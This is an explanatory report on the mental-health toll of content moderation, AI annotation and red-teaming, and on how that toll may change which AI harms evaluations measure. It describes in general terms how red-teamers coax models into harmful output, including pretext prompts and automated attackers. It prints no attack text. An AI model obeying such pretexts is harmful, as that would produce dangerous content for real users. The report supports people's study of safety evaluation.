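# Psychological harm to annotators and red-teamers, and its effect on which AI harms get measured

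## What does measuring a harmful AI output require people to do?

Developers run harm evaluations to find out how often, and how badly, AI systems produce harmful output, such as encouragement of suicide, racist abuse or sexual images of children. Software automates much of this testing, but at several points a person usually has to write, read or watch the material. Social media companies have long employed content moderators for a similar task. Moderators review what users post and decide whether it breaks the platform's rules, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The people who test AI systems may face the same danger. If they do, anything that drives them from the work, or shields them from the worst material, might also change which harms developers measure and how well.

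### From a list of harms to a score

AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on safety, is a good example of the usual sequence. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that builds standard tests for AI, ran the project, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark was built.

Measurement starts with a list of harms. A working group, mostly researchers and engineers, agreed on and defined 12 categories. Under the suicide and self-harm category, a chatbot may describe the subject or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. People at this stage mostly work on definitions, so their exposure (the amount and severity of disturbing material a worker reads, sees, hears or writes) is probably low.

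The list of harms strongly affects what a test can detect. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) presents a safety test with 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels below those. Models with similar overall failure rates failed in markedly different categories, and they differed more at the narrower level, so a single total can hide a serious weakness. Many testers don't write their own list. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Those who reused a collection generally adopted its definitions of harm and rarely questioned them. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic habits than about the large labs.

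An evaluation's coverage is the range of harms, severities, languages and media it tests. Practitioners often use the word more narrowly, to mean how much of the space of possible prompts an attack explores. AILuminate's first version covered 12 categories of harm in English text, with one prompt and one reply at a time.

Next, people write the prompts. MLCommons bought 24,000 from three suppliers, 12,000 for practice and 12,000 that it keeps secret for grading, with 1,000 per category in each set. The suppliers wrote as two imagined users, one who asks outright for something harmful and one who offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Writing a self-harm prompt therefore means working out what a suicidal person, or someone who wants to harm them, would type.

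Large developers now use AI models to do part of this writing. For the conversational tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, staff policy experts specified a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then played that user. The test of influence operations used 16 such scenarios to produce 160 conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead describes using difficult conversations from the company's own products and attacks written by models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier systems.

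When the prompts are fixed, a program sends them to each model and stores the replies, and nobody needs to read anything at this stage. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output in order to find its faults. When they do this by hand, they read each reply, change their approach and try again. This persistence affects the result. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, an automated attacker raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

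The next step is labeling, which is done by annotators, or data labelers, who label data for training or testing AI systems. In a harm evaluation, the label usually records whether a reply broke the rule. MLCommons published the instructions it gave annotators for an earlier version of its benchmark in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). The annotators had to judge 2,000 chatbot responses on subjects that included self-harm and child abuse. Their instructions opened with a content warning and advice to take regular breaks. They were to mark a response unsafe if any part of it was unsafe, so they had to read the whole response before marking it safe.

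Label quality is how closely labels match the judgement they are meant to record, and it can be poor even when annotators are careful. Some of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees struggled with replies that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Another wondered whether useless instructions for a bomb should count as harmful. For AILuminate, three people labeled each sampled reply and the majority decided. The majority can still be wrong, and MLCommons separately asked a psychiatry group at Stanford to label self-harm replies, reasoning that specialists would catch unacceptable ones that an average annotator may miss.

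Those human labels covered only a sample of the replies. MLCommons used them to train and check an automated judge, a classifier or language model that scores outputs as harmful or harmless in place of a person. AILuminate's judge, a panel of several models, scores the rest of the replies. OpenAI also reported using "LLM-based grading models" to score its published mental-health tests for GPT-5. Ghosh and colleagues name judge error as the largest source of uncertainty they observed in their scores.

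The score itself is simple:

score = (number of harmful replies ÷ total number of replies) × 100%

The usual measure in adversarial tests is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced harmful output. The rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If each try has an independent 2% chance of working, the rate per try is 2%, but an attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). OpenAI's test against persistent attackers uses a stricter standard, under which the model gets credit only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

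### How much reading one test takes

A small self-harm evaluation in which people do all the labeling could take 100 hours of work. In this invented but realistically sized example, a team gives 500 prompts to 4 models and collects 2,000 outputs. Three annotators read every output, which makes 6,000 readings at a minute each.

At eight hours a day, the job would take 12.5 person-days. If the employer allows only two hours a day on such material, it would take 50 person-days. Three annotators working at the same time would then need about 17 working days, and each would have read all 2,000 outputs.

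The test would still be fairly imprecise. If one model produced no harmful replies to its 500 prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). AILuminate gives its top grade only to systems that fail no more than 0.1% of the time. To support that claim, the team would need about 3,000 prompts per model with no failures. For four models, that means 36,000 readings, which would take 600 hours, or 300 person-days under the two-hour limit.

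Three people would also need roughly that many hours to read one chatbot's replies to AILuminate's 12,000 secret prompts. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had run a red-teaming competition that produced more than 2 million chats. Reading each chat once at the same pace would take over 33,000 hours.

However, hours of reading are a poor measure of exposure. If the four models fail 2% of the time, only about 40 of the 2,000 outputs are harmful, and most of the rest are refusals or referrals to a helpline. The annotator still sees the prompts, which may themselves be distressing. As models improve, annotators on a fixed test should see less harmful output per hour. This doesn't apply to red-teamers, whose job is to keep going until the model fails.

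### Who does the work

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) sort red-teamers by pay, expertise and tie to the organizer. Much the same groups do labeling work. Some are hired professionals, such as security analysts or doctors. Others are contractors who work for a vendor, an outside company that employs or contracts annotators, moderators or red-teamers for an AI developer or platform. Gig workers take single tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Volunteers work unpaid, out of interest or to learn.

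All of these arrangements have been used at prominent developers and events. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023 (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024). In an early project at Anthropic, several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoked the model and judged its replies, so the same person could be red-teamer and annotator in one sitting. Anthropic still engages workers through data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its contracts require those platforms to meet what it calls crowd worker wellness standards. Arrangements at universities are looser. Eight of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used some human evaluation. One hired annotators on Mechanical Turk, while others used students or collaborators.

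Most of what researchers know about psychological injury in this kind of work comes from moderators. Some of it should carry over to annotators and red-teamers, because their work is similarly repetitive and, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, covers largely the same subjects: graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, and child abuse.

Content moderators often look at photographs and video of things that happened to real people. An annotator who labels chatbot replies may read only text that a machine made up, though one who labels images for training may see much the same material as a moderator. Applying the rate of illness among video moderators directly to people who read chatbot transcripts would therefore be a mistake.

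Red-teamers also differ in that they help create the material. They may have to think as a trafficker or a harasser would, plan what that person would ask for, and then judge how useful the answer is. Gillespie and colleagues single out the risk of moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Moderators can suffer it too, for instance when they leave up a post that they find vile but the rules allow. Writing such material oneself is plausibly a different experience, but Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on red-teamers, and their essay presents no new data.

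### When exposure at work counts as trauma

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. It affects therapists, emergency workers and some moderators. PTSD is a formal diagnosis with narrower criteria.

In the United States, the standard definition of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is in the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. A diagnosis requires exposure to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence" (Pai, Suris and North, *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, 2017). Criterion A4 covers repeated or extreme exposure to the aversive details of such events, but excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is work-related. The revised edition keeps that exception (Epocrates, *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic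 Stress Disorder*, 2024). A moderator who watches filmed killings all week can therefore meet the criterion, while a user who watches the same films at home cannot. The diagnosis also requires symptoms such as intrusive memories and avoidance.

The previous edition did not say whether media reports counted as witnessing an event. Researchers who counted them could treat nearly everyone in the United States as exposed to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one estimate on that basis came to 11 million probable cases of PTSD. The exclusion keeps such estimates down, but people whose exposure it leaves out can still have symptoms. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* cites research on the Boston Marathon bombings that linked media exposure to higher acute stress than direct exposure.

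The work exception makes a PTSD diagnosis possible for people who test AI systems, but the definition of trauma may still exclude a lot of what they read. Months of reading racist abuse can wear a person down without involving death, serious injury or sexual violence. When a model invents a suicide or a murder, it is unclear whether the text gives details of an "actual or threatened" event. Counts of PTSD could therefore miss much of the distress in this work.

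### How injury might change what gets measured

The hypothesis is that harm to workers, or the effort to prevent it, reduces the coverage of harm evaluations or the quality of their labels. This could happen in three ways.

- **People leave or refuse the work.** The team loses experienced readers, or loses labels on the items that nobody wants to read.
- **Protective rules limit what people may see.** In the example above, a two-hour limit quadrupled the number of person-days. A team with a fixed deadline would have to hire more annotators or test less.
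- **Machines replace people.** An automated judge scores the outputs, or a model writes the attacks, and the results then depend on how well the machine recognizes harm.

Each of these requires evidence that the exposure hurts people or that employers fear it will, that somebody acts on this, and that the action changes what the evaluation can detect. A gap in coverage may also have causes unrelated to distress, such as cost, scale, law and habit. These causes are hardest to separate in the case of automation. Zhang and colleagues report that its supporters argue it saves time and money, spares red-teamers distress, and allows testing on a larger scale. A developer facing 600 hours of reading would have good reason to use an automated judge even if the reading caused no distress.

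## How much psychological harm does reviewing disturbing content cause?

In the main surveys, between a third and a half of content moderators score above the level that suggests depression. Clinical interviews find far fewer with a diagnosable illness. None of these studies measured moderators before they took the job, so it is unclear how much of their distress the work caused. There is even less evidence on annotators who label AI output, with only a few small surveys and interviews, whose findings conflict.

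### What moderators describe

Much of the research on moderators comes from Middlesex University in London. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 full-time moderators from eight countries, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Images from work intruded on these moderators' thoughts, often in particular situations. Some had to pause during sex to push the images away. Others had them when they were around a child, and a couple avoided children because of it. Many had grown more cynical about people, and a couple of the women had become suspicious of men in general. Moderators commonly coped by shutting down emotionally, which usually took a few months to learn. One said that colleagues "transform into robots", and another tried to think of the material as a TV series. A couple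 wondered whether being able to do the job meant that something was wrong with them.

These effects resemble the symptoms of trauma, but the interviewers asked open questions and used no diagnostic test, so the study can't show how many of the 11 had PTSD. The interviews may also overstate how widespread the effects are. Some moderators said at first that the job didn't affect them, but always gave an example of how it did when questioned further. The researchers suspect these moderators were reluctant to talk, which is plausible, but most people in a stressful job could probably give an example if pressed.

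In the interviews, one moderator said that turnover was higher on the most traumatic content than on bullying or election misinformation. Interviewees also reported that staff often left when they had children or planned to. These are impressions, because the study didn't count departures. If annotators behave the same way, an evaluation team would lose experienced annotators first from work on the most severe harms.

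Some interviewees found text more upsetting than images. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues also quote a hate speech moderator from earlier research, who had words and pictures flash through their mind without warning and caught themselves scanning strangers' tattoos for hate symbols. So we can't assume that reading text for a living, as most annotators of chatbot replies do, is safe.

Doctors sometimes diagnose PTSD in moderators. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient at a hospital in Barcelona. One explanation, discussed in *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), is social fear learning, in which people learn to fear things by watching others get hurt. This is usually protective, as when someone sees a car accident on the news and starts to avoid that intersection, but it can also leave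 a person with intrusive memories and constant alertness. Watching others get hurt leads to lasting illness less often than direct danger does, and even after direct trauma most people don't develop PTSD.

### From questionnaires to diagnoses

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, also provide the most thorough measurements so far. Microsoft funded the research but had no role in its design or analysis. Their first study surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators were 28 years old on average, and most were men and earned $30,000 a year or less. They spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds handled content showing physical or sexual abuse of children.

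On the questionnaires, 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression and 25.9% above the cutoff for PTSD. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8%. Its text loosely applies this figure to the whole sample, but it is 43 of the 90 people who reported the kind of traumatic event the DSM-5 requires for PTSD. The 25.9% is the same 43 people out of all 166, apparently with the other 76 counted as having no PTSD symptoms. Some of those 76 may have had symptoms without thinking of their job as a trauma, in which case 25.9% is too low.

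The second study was smaller but included a comparison group and clinical interviews. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people in the same area who labeled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing content. The groups were similar in age, income and working hours. Everyone filled in the questionnaires, and then trainee clinical psychologists, supervised by licensed psychologists, interviewed each person to assess them for specific disorders.

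| Measure | Moderators (19) | Labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above PTSD cutoff (questionnaire) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above depression cutoff (questionnaire) | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression (interview) | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 10.5% | 38.5% |

According to the questionnaire, 5 of the 19 moderators probably had PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only 1. Questionnaires normally produce higher counts than interviews. A questionnaire adds up the severity of symptoms such as poor sleep, poor concentration and feeling on edge, many of which also occur in people who are depressed or exhausted. An interviewer checks whether the symptoms relate to a traumatic event and whether the person has enough of each type to meet the definition of PTSD.

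When an illness is fairly rare, even a good questionnaire flags many people who don't have it. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in 100 moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 4 of them but also wrongly flags 15% of the other 95. It would flag about 18 people, 14 of them wrongly, so the rate on the questionnaire would be 18% when the true rate was 5%.

The questionnaire and the interviews may also have covered different events. About two-thirds of the comparison group reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire, presumably from their private lives. The interviewers recorded only one such person in that group, which suggests they counted only what people had seen at work. If so, some of the moderators who passed the questionnaire cutoff may have had symptoms from events outside work.

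The interviews can't establish the true rate either, because they included only 19 moderators. One case in 19 is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%.

In the comparison group, whose members weren't supposed to see disturbing material, 15.4% still scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaires and 30.8% above the depression cutoff. The moderators' rates were both about 11 percentage points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues also compare the moderators with the general population, where up to 8.4% of people have PTSD in a given year and up to 10.4% have depression. Those figures come from diagnostic interviews, so comparing them with questionnaire results exaggerates the difference. However, the comparison group may have been unusually distressed. Support staff deal with frustrated customers all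 day, and this group had much higher rates of hazardous drinking than the moderators. The true excess among moderators could therefore be larger than 11 points.

#### A large difference in severity

The interviewers also rated how severe each person's PTSD symptoms were, and the groups' average ratings were one and a half standard deviations apart (d = 1.50). Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

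The average scores were 5.6 for moderators and 0.04 for the comparison group, on a scale that runs to 80, so the typical moderator's symptoms were mild. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, but only 1 of the 26 others did, and that person scored 1 point. The group's average is 0.04 if everyone else in it counts as zero. A technical support worker who slept badly and felt constantly on edge would apparently have added nothing to the comparison group's score. The moderators did have symptoms that they connected with their work, which the comparison group almost by definition could not have. The self-report questionnaire apparently also counted people without a qualifying trauma as zero, but it asked about trauma over a person's whole life, so most of the comparison group could score. On that measure, the two groups' PTSD severity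 did not differ significantly.

The mood disorder result is also fragile. The paper reports that moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had one.

When the researchers assessed the participants again three months later, the interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe (d = 1.21). One moderator and nobody in the comparison group met the criteria for PTSD. Moderators now reported more intrusive memories from work than the comparison group, whereas at the start the groups had differed only in how upsetting the worst memory was. The differences in interviewer-rated depression, mood disorders and physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach problems were no longer significant. In samples this small, some differences will gain or lose significance by chance. Three months is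 also too short to show the effects of doing this work for several years.

### Does more exposure do more harm?

The studies seem to disagree about whether people who see more disturbing material suffer more. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. Of the 188 who completed a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Moderators who saw distressing content daily had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month.

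Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that daily hours spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression once they controlled for other features of the work. A poor workplace culture predicted depression in both of their samples, but it did not predict PTSD.

Both findings can be true, partly because the two teams measured exposure differently. The Middlesex survey compared people who saw distressing things daily with people who rarely did. Gauthier's team asked moderators how many hours a day they spent on such content, and most gave similar answers. The most common answer was two hours in the international sample and three in the American one, and few people went far beyond four, probably because employers limit it. Comparing people with such similar exposure reveals little about whether the exposure is harmful.

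The estimate for hours is also too imprecise to rule out either a sizable effect or no effect. Among the 90 trauma-exposed moderators in the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.91. At the top of that range, four extra hours a day would add almost 8 points, which is a lot relative to the cutoff of 27.5.

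Statistical adjustment also explains some of the disagreement, because the Middlesex result weakens in much the same way. Before adjustment, moderators with daily exposure scored 3.35 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those with rare exposure. Spence and colleagues then adjusted for three features of the workplace: whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The difference fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant. These three features accounted for about 23% of the variation in distress, while exposure had accounted for less than 3%.

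A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the workplace, rather than the content, does the harm. Badly run companies might both isolate their moderators and give them more of the worst material, in which case exposure would only look harmful. But exposure might also do some of its damage through workplace factors. A moderator who sees abuse every day might withdraw from colleagues, for example, and adjusting for support from colleagues would then hide part of the abuse's effect. Distress could also come first, and the researchers suggest that feeling bad about breaks may be a symptom rather than a cause.

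The problem is worse in Gauthier's analysis. The model used to test hours of exposure also included the number of intrusive memories from work and how upsetting the worst one was. Intrusive memories are a core symptom of PTSD, and disturbing content causes them here. If longer hours cause more upsetting memories, a model that holds those memories constant will show little effect of hours on PTSD.

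The measure of workplace culture has a similar weakness. Most of the 13 statements are about things like support from coworkers and access to counseling, but others include "My work is dangerous to my health" and "My work makes me feel that there are evil people in the world." Moderators who agreed with these got a lower culture score. A moderator depressed by the content might well agree with both, so the link between culture and depression may partly reflect the effect of the content itself.

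Research on other jobs gives some reason to think that the amount of exposure matters. Shoji, Lesnierowska and colleagues (2015), in *What Comes First, Job Burnout or Secondary Traumatic Stress?*, note that frequency has predicted secondary traumatic stress more consistently than other measures of indirect exposure. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, which is about people who handle evidence of crimes, cites studies that found no effect of a heavy workload in general, and contrasts general workload with time spent on disturbing material.

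Seeing disturbing material every day is probably worse than seeing it once a month, and decent working conditions probably help a lot. No one knows whether four hours a day is worse than two, so evaluation planners have no firm evidence for the two-hour limit in the earlier example, which quadrupled the number of person-days. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies that track what happens when employers change their exposure limits, which would be a much better test than more surveys.

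### Who is missing from the surveys

The prevalence figures also depend on who answers. Distressed moderators may be more likely to answer an open survey about mental health, which would raise the rates, or less willing to spend time thinking about work, which would lower them. The Middlesex group has since made a rough check on this. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found moderate-to-severe distress in 24.4% of moderators at a single company where 80% responded, compared with 34.6% in the open survey. The lower figure is consistent with distressed moderators being more likely to answer the open survey, but the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Diagnoses that people obtain for a lawsuit, such as those of Facebook moderators in Kenya, are even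 less representative.

All of these surveys also leave out people who have already quit. If the worst affected leave, the moderators who remain will look healthier than the full group who ever did the job. The Middlesex interviewees described something like this, an early period in which new moderators either adjusted or left. Such departures may also explain why the Middlesex survey found no link between distress and years in the role.

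Following the same people over time should help, but only if few drop out. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators in the resilience program at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Their average secondary traumatic stress stayed flat, at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and their burnout rose slightly. The researchers, who work for TaskUs, suggest that the program may have protected the moderators.

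The study can't show this, because it had no control group. TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience, so its moderators may cope better than most. And the third and last survey covered only 131 of the original 311 moderators. Going by the published averages, those 131 had begun with a stress score of 20.2, and the other 180 with about 21.8. The difference could be due to chance, and some of the 180 had started too late to take the third survey, but it is also consistent with the more distressed moderators leaving.

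The biggest gap is the lack of measurements from before the job. TaskUs took its first readings after moderators had worked there for about two months on average, so some harm may already have occurred. Gauthier and colleagues found that 11 of their 19 American moderators had had major depression at some point, about twice the rate in the comparison group, but some of those episodes may have come before they became moderators. People with a history of depression could be more likely to take this kind of work, or to volunteer for a study of it. Data collection ran from June 2021 to August 2024, so it began during the pandemic, when many people were isolated and anxious for other reasons.

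Questionnaire cutoffs inflate the rates and the departure of distressed workers lowers them, while self-selection and missing baselines could do either. A reasonable reading is that a substantial minority of moderators have serious distress, that a smaller number have PTSD, and that the work causes an unknown share of both. The intrusive images are the best evidence that the content itself does harm, because people describe seeing material from their jobs. Low mood and poor sleep are harder to trace to a cause.

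### What is known about annotators

Few studies have directly examined people who label toxic text or AI output. AlEmadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, conclude that prolonged exposure to hate speech affects annotators' mental and physical health, but they reviewed existing literature and collected no new data.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from two surveys that Google DeepMind ran alongside its research. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues had annotators rate how toxic a language model's text was, and regularly asked them how the task affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without negative language. Counting each annotator's most negative answer, 62.3% said that the task had a more negative effect (30.2% "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more"), 26.4% said that it was about the same, and 11.3%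 said that it affected them less. The researchers had already limited the share of clearly toxic samples to 30% to protect the annotators.

For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese and colleagues had people try to provoke a chatbot into breaking rules and rate its replies. In only 12 of 533 well-being surveys (2.3%) did participants report a more negative effect than from similar tasks.

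The 62.3% and 2.3% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of surveys, and one person could fill in many surveys. If 50 people had completed the 533 surveys, and each of the 12 bad reports came from a different person, the rate would be 24% when counted per person, as Welbl's team did. The actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many people completed the surveys.

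The work may also have been easier to bear because Glaese and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless subjects and let annotators skip tasks. They suggest that this helped, but they didn't test it. If annotators skipped the items that would have upset them most, skipping may have protected them but also reduced the number of labels on the worst material.

Neither survey measured illness. An annotator can find a task more unpleasant than usual and be fine the next day, and another can develop symptoms months after the project ends. The surveys show that toxic text bothers many annotators even when a machine wrote it, and that the number bothered depends heavily on how researchers count.

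A broader study shows how hard it is to study annotators separately from moderators. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or tested AI systems. Of the 36 who labeled data, 24 also worked as moderators. If someone in both jobs has nightmares, it is difficult to tell which job caused them.

Reviewing images may be more harmful than reviewing text, as research on moderators suggests. The red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said the work was especially hard mentally for people who label graphic or pornographic AI output. One called it mentally exhausting and compared an hour or two of it to taking part in a psychological experiment. In one case, the teams that handled AI-generated pornography were mostly male at first. A senior colleague said that looking at it affected his sex life, and over time women took over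 all of this work. If men and women judge sexual images differently, a change like this would also alter the labels.

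## Does red-teaming harm people in ways that reviewing does not?

There are good reasons to think that writing harmful requests affects people differently from reading the results, but none of the available studies compares the two directly. The evidence is an argument based largely on other jobs, interviews with a few red-teamers, an early study at Anthropic, and an experiment with 20 people. Distress rose sharply in the experiment, but reading the same material might have had the same effect.

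### Interactional labor

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, make the fullest case that red-teaming, which they call "interactional labor", has dangers of its own. A red-teamer plays a malicious user, works out what harm that user might do, coaxes the model into helping, records the result and starts again. A moderator succeeds by removing a racist post, whereas a red-teamer testing for racism succeeds when the model produces something racist. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

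Pendse and colleagues expect this to cause moral injury, as well as poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Moderators also report intrusive thoughts and alertness, so the more distinctive claim is about guilt and self-image. The paper draws on a theory that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they ought to be. Someone who finds they are good at inventing abuse might see such a gap. Gillespie and colleagues raise a similar worry about a "loss of self", which sometimes affects undercover police officers who break rules for a good cause.

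Much of the scientific support comes from studies of people who took part in real violence. Several studies found that American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers adjusted for how much violence they had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These findings suggest that taking part can do harm beyond that of watching. But the veterans killed real people, whereas a red-teamer types a request to a machine, normally so that the developer can prevent the harm.

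Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants give someone what they believe are painful electric shocks. Participants in the virtual version knew that the person they were shocking wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the virtual person communicated only by text. So knowing that a victim is fictional doesn't protect people completely. However, the experiment measured stress during the task, not lasting injury. Many red-team conversations also have no victim, such as those in which a red-teamer asks for propaganda and gets an essay.

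Reviewing may also harm people in ways that red-teaming does not. Red-teamers generally know what kind of material is coming, because they asked for it, and can often stop when they like. A moderator working through a queue may not know what the next item will show.

### Safeguards borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues divide red-teaming into four activities and match each to a job where people already have ways of coping with something similar.

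| Part of red-teaming | Similar job | Problem in that job | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actor | Confusing a character's thoughts with one's own | Time to step out of the role, group debriefing, a separate username for the work |
| Anticipating harm | Therapist | Losing compassion, feeling that the work is futile | Varied assignments, a sense of shared purpose |
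| Recording harmful output | Conflict photographer | Trauma from handling disturbing images | Personal exposure limits, rituals before and after work, in-house staff who recognize distress |
| Reviewing it repeatedly | Content moderator | Accumulating distress | Peer support, confidential care, news of what the work achieved |

The comparison with actors is probably the most useful, because actors also pretend to do harm without hurting anyone. Some actors who played depressed or seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Acting teachers therefore recommend "de-roling", which means doing something after a performance to separate oneself from the character. One technique is to think of the character as another person. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which presents a tool for writing adversarial prompts through invented characters, similarly suggests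 that describing a malicious user in the third person may give red-teamers more emotional distance than speaking as that user. But it's unclear how well the comparison holds, because an actor may play one character for weeks, while a red-teamer may try several in an afternoon.

Some conflict photographers think of disturbing images as being like radiation, where the danger depends on the dose. They watch for personal warning signs, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick, and cut back when these appear. Red-teamers could easily do the same. This would cost employers little, so they may be tempted to leave the whole problem to the workers.

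These safeguards are all proposed by analogy, and Pendse and colleagues didn't test any of them on red-teamers. The evidence from moderators, whose work is closer to red-teaming, is mixed. In the Middlesex survey, moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, but those who used mental health services did not have significantly less. Pendse and colleagues also misstate that survey's main result. They report that 93.1% of moderators had moderate-to-severe distress, which is more than twice the real figure.

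### What red-teamers report

Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on two sources for red-teamers' own experiences. One is a 2024 essay in the *Boston Globe* by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done red-teaming themselves. They described a deep emotional toll and a gruesome picture of a dead face that they expected to remember for far too long. An annotator who had to label that picture might remember it too, so this example is better evidence about exposure than about role-play.

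The other source is *AURA*, for which Zhang and colleagues combined their survey with 22 interviews in mid-2023. Only nine of the 67 people surveyed did any red-teaming, and four of those also moderated content and labeled data. Seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, but only one of them did it exclusively.

The interviews give some support to the idea of interactional labor. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making a model produce harmful output. Another red-teamer found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts and think "I didn't come up with this." The output can be just as vile whoever wrote the prompt, so the relief seems to come from not having written it. This comment is the study's clearest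 sign that authorship itself matters, but it comes from only one person.

The survey is harder to interpret. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content, and the typical stretch was 3.5 hours. Only five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support, compared with 72% of everyone surveyed. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because the job was new. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to use support, while another said the well-being sessions "are not for vendors." Low use can therefore mean that people are fine or that they have no access.

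Across the full sample, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse. Zhang and colleagues give these scores only for the whole sample, so the results don't show whether red-teamers did better or worse than the rest. In later workshops with 14 workers, moral injury was one of the three problems participants were least inclined to agree with. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against moral injury in red-teaming.

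Pendse and colleagues go beyond the data when they say that red-teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. Selinger and Leong's essay is a personal account, and *AURA* mostly covers moderators and labelers and did not test anyone for PTSD. A fair reading is that some red-teamers feel guilty or disturbed, but nobody knows how many.

Some of the strain may have little to do with harmful content. In *Organization Matters*, a study based on 17 interviews in China, red-teamers described being outnumbered by colleagues who defended the product and didn't welcome their success. One said his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win. Another said managers were furious about what his team had found and ordered it to stop the attacks. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, so workers relied on each other or kept quiet. Annotators rarely have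 to embarrass their employer to do well, so the jobs may differ in this way. Pressure from managers, rather than psychological harm, could also explain gaps in testing, because a manager can end a test even when everyone on the red team is healthy.

### Anthropic's early study

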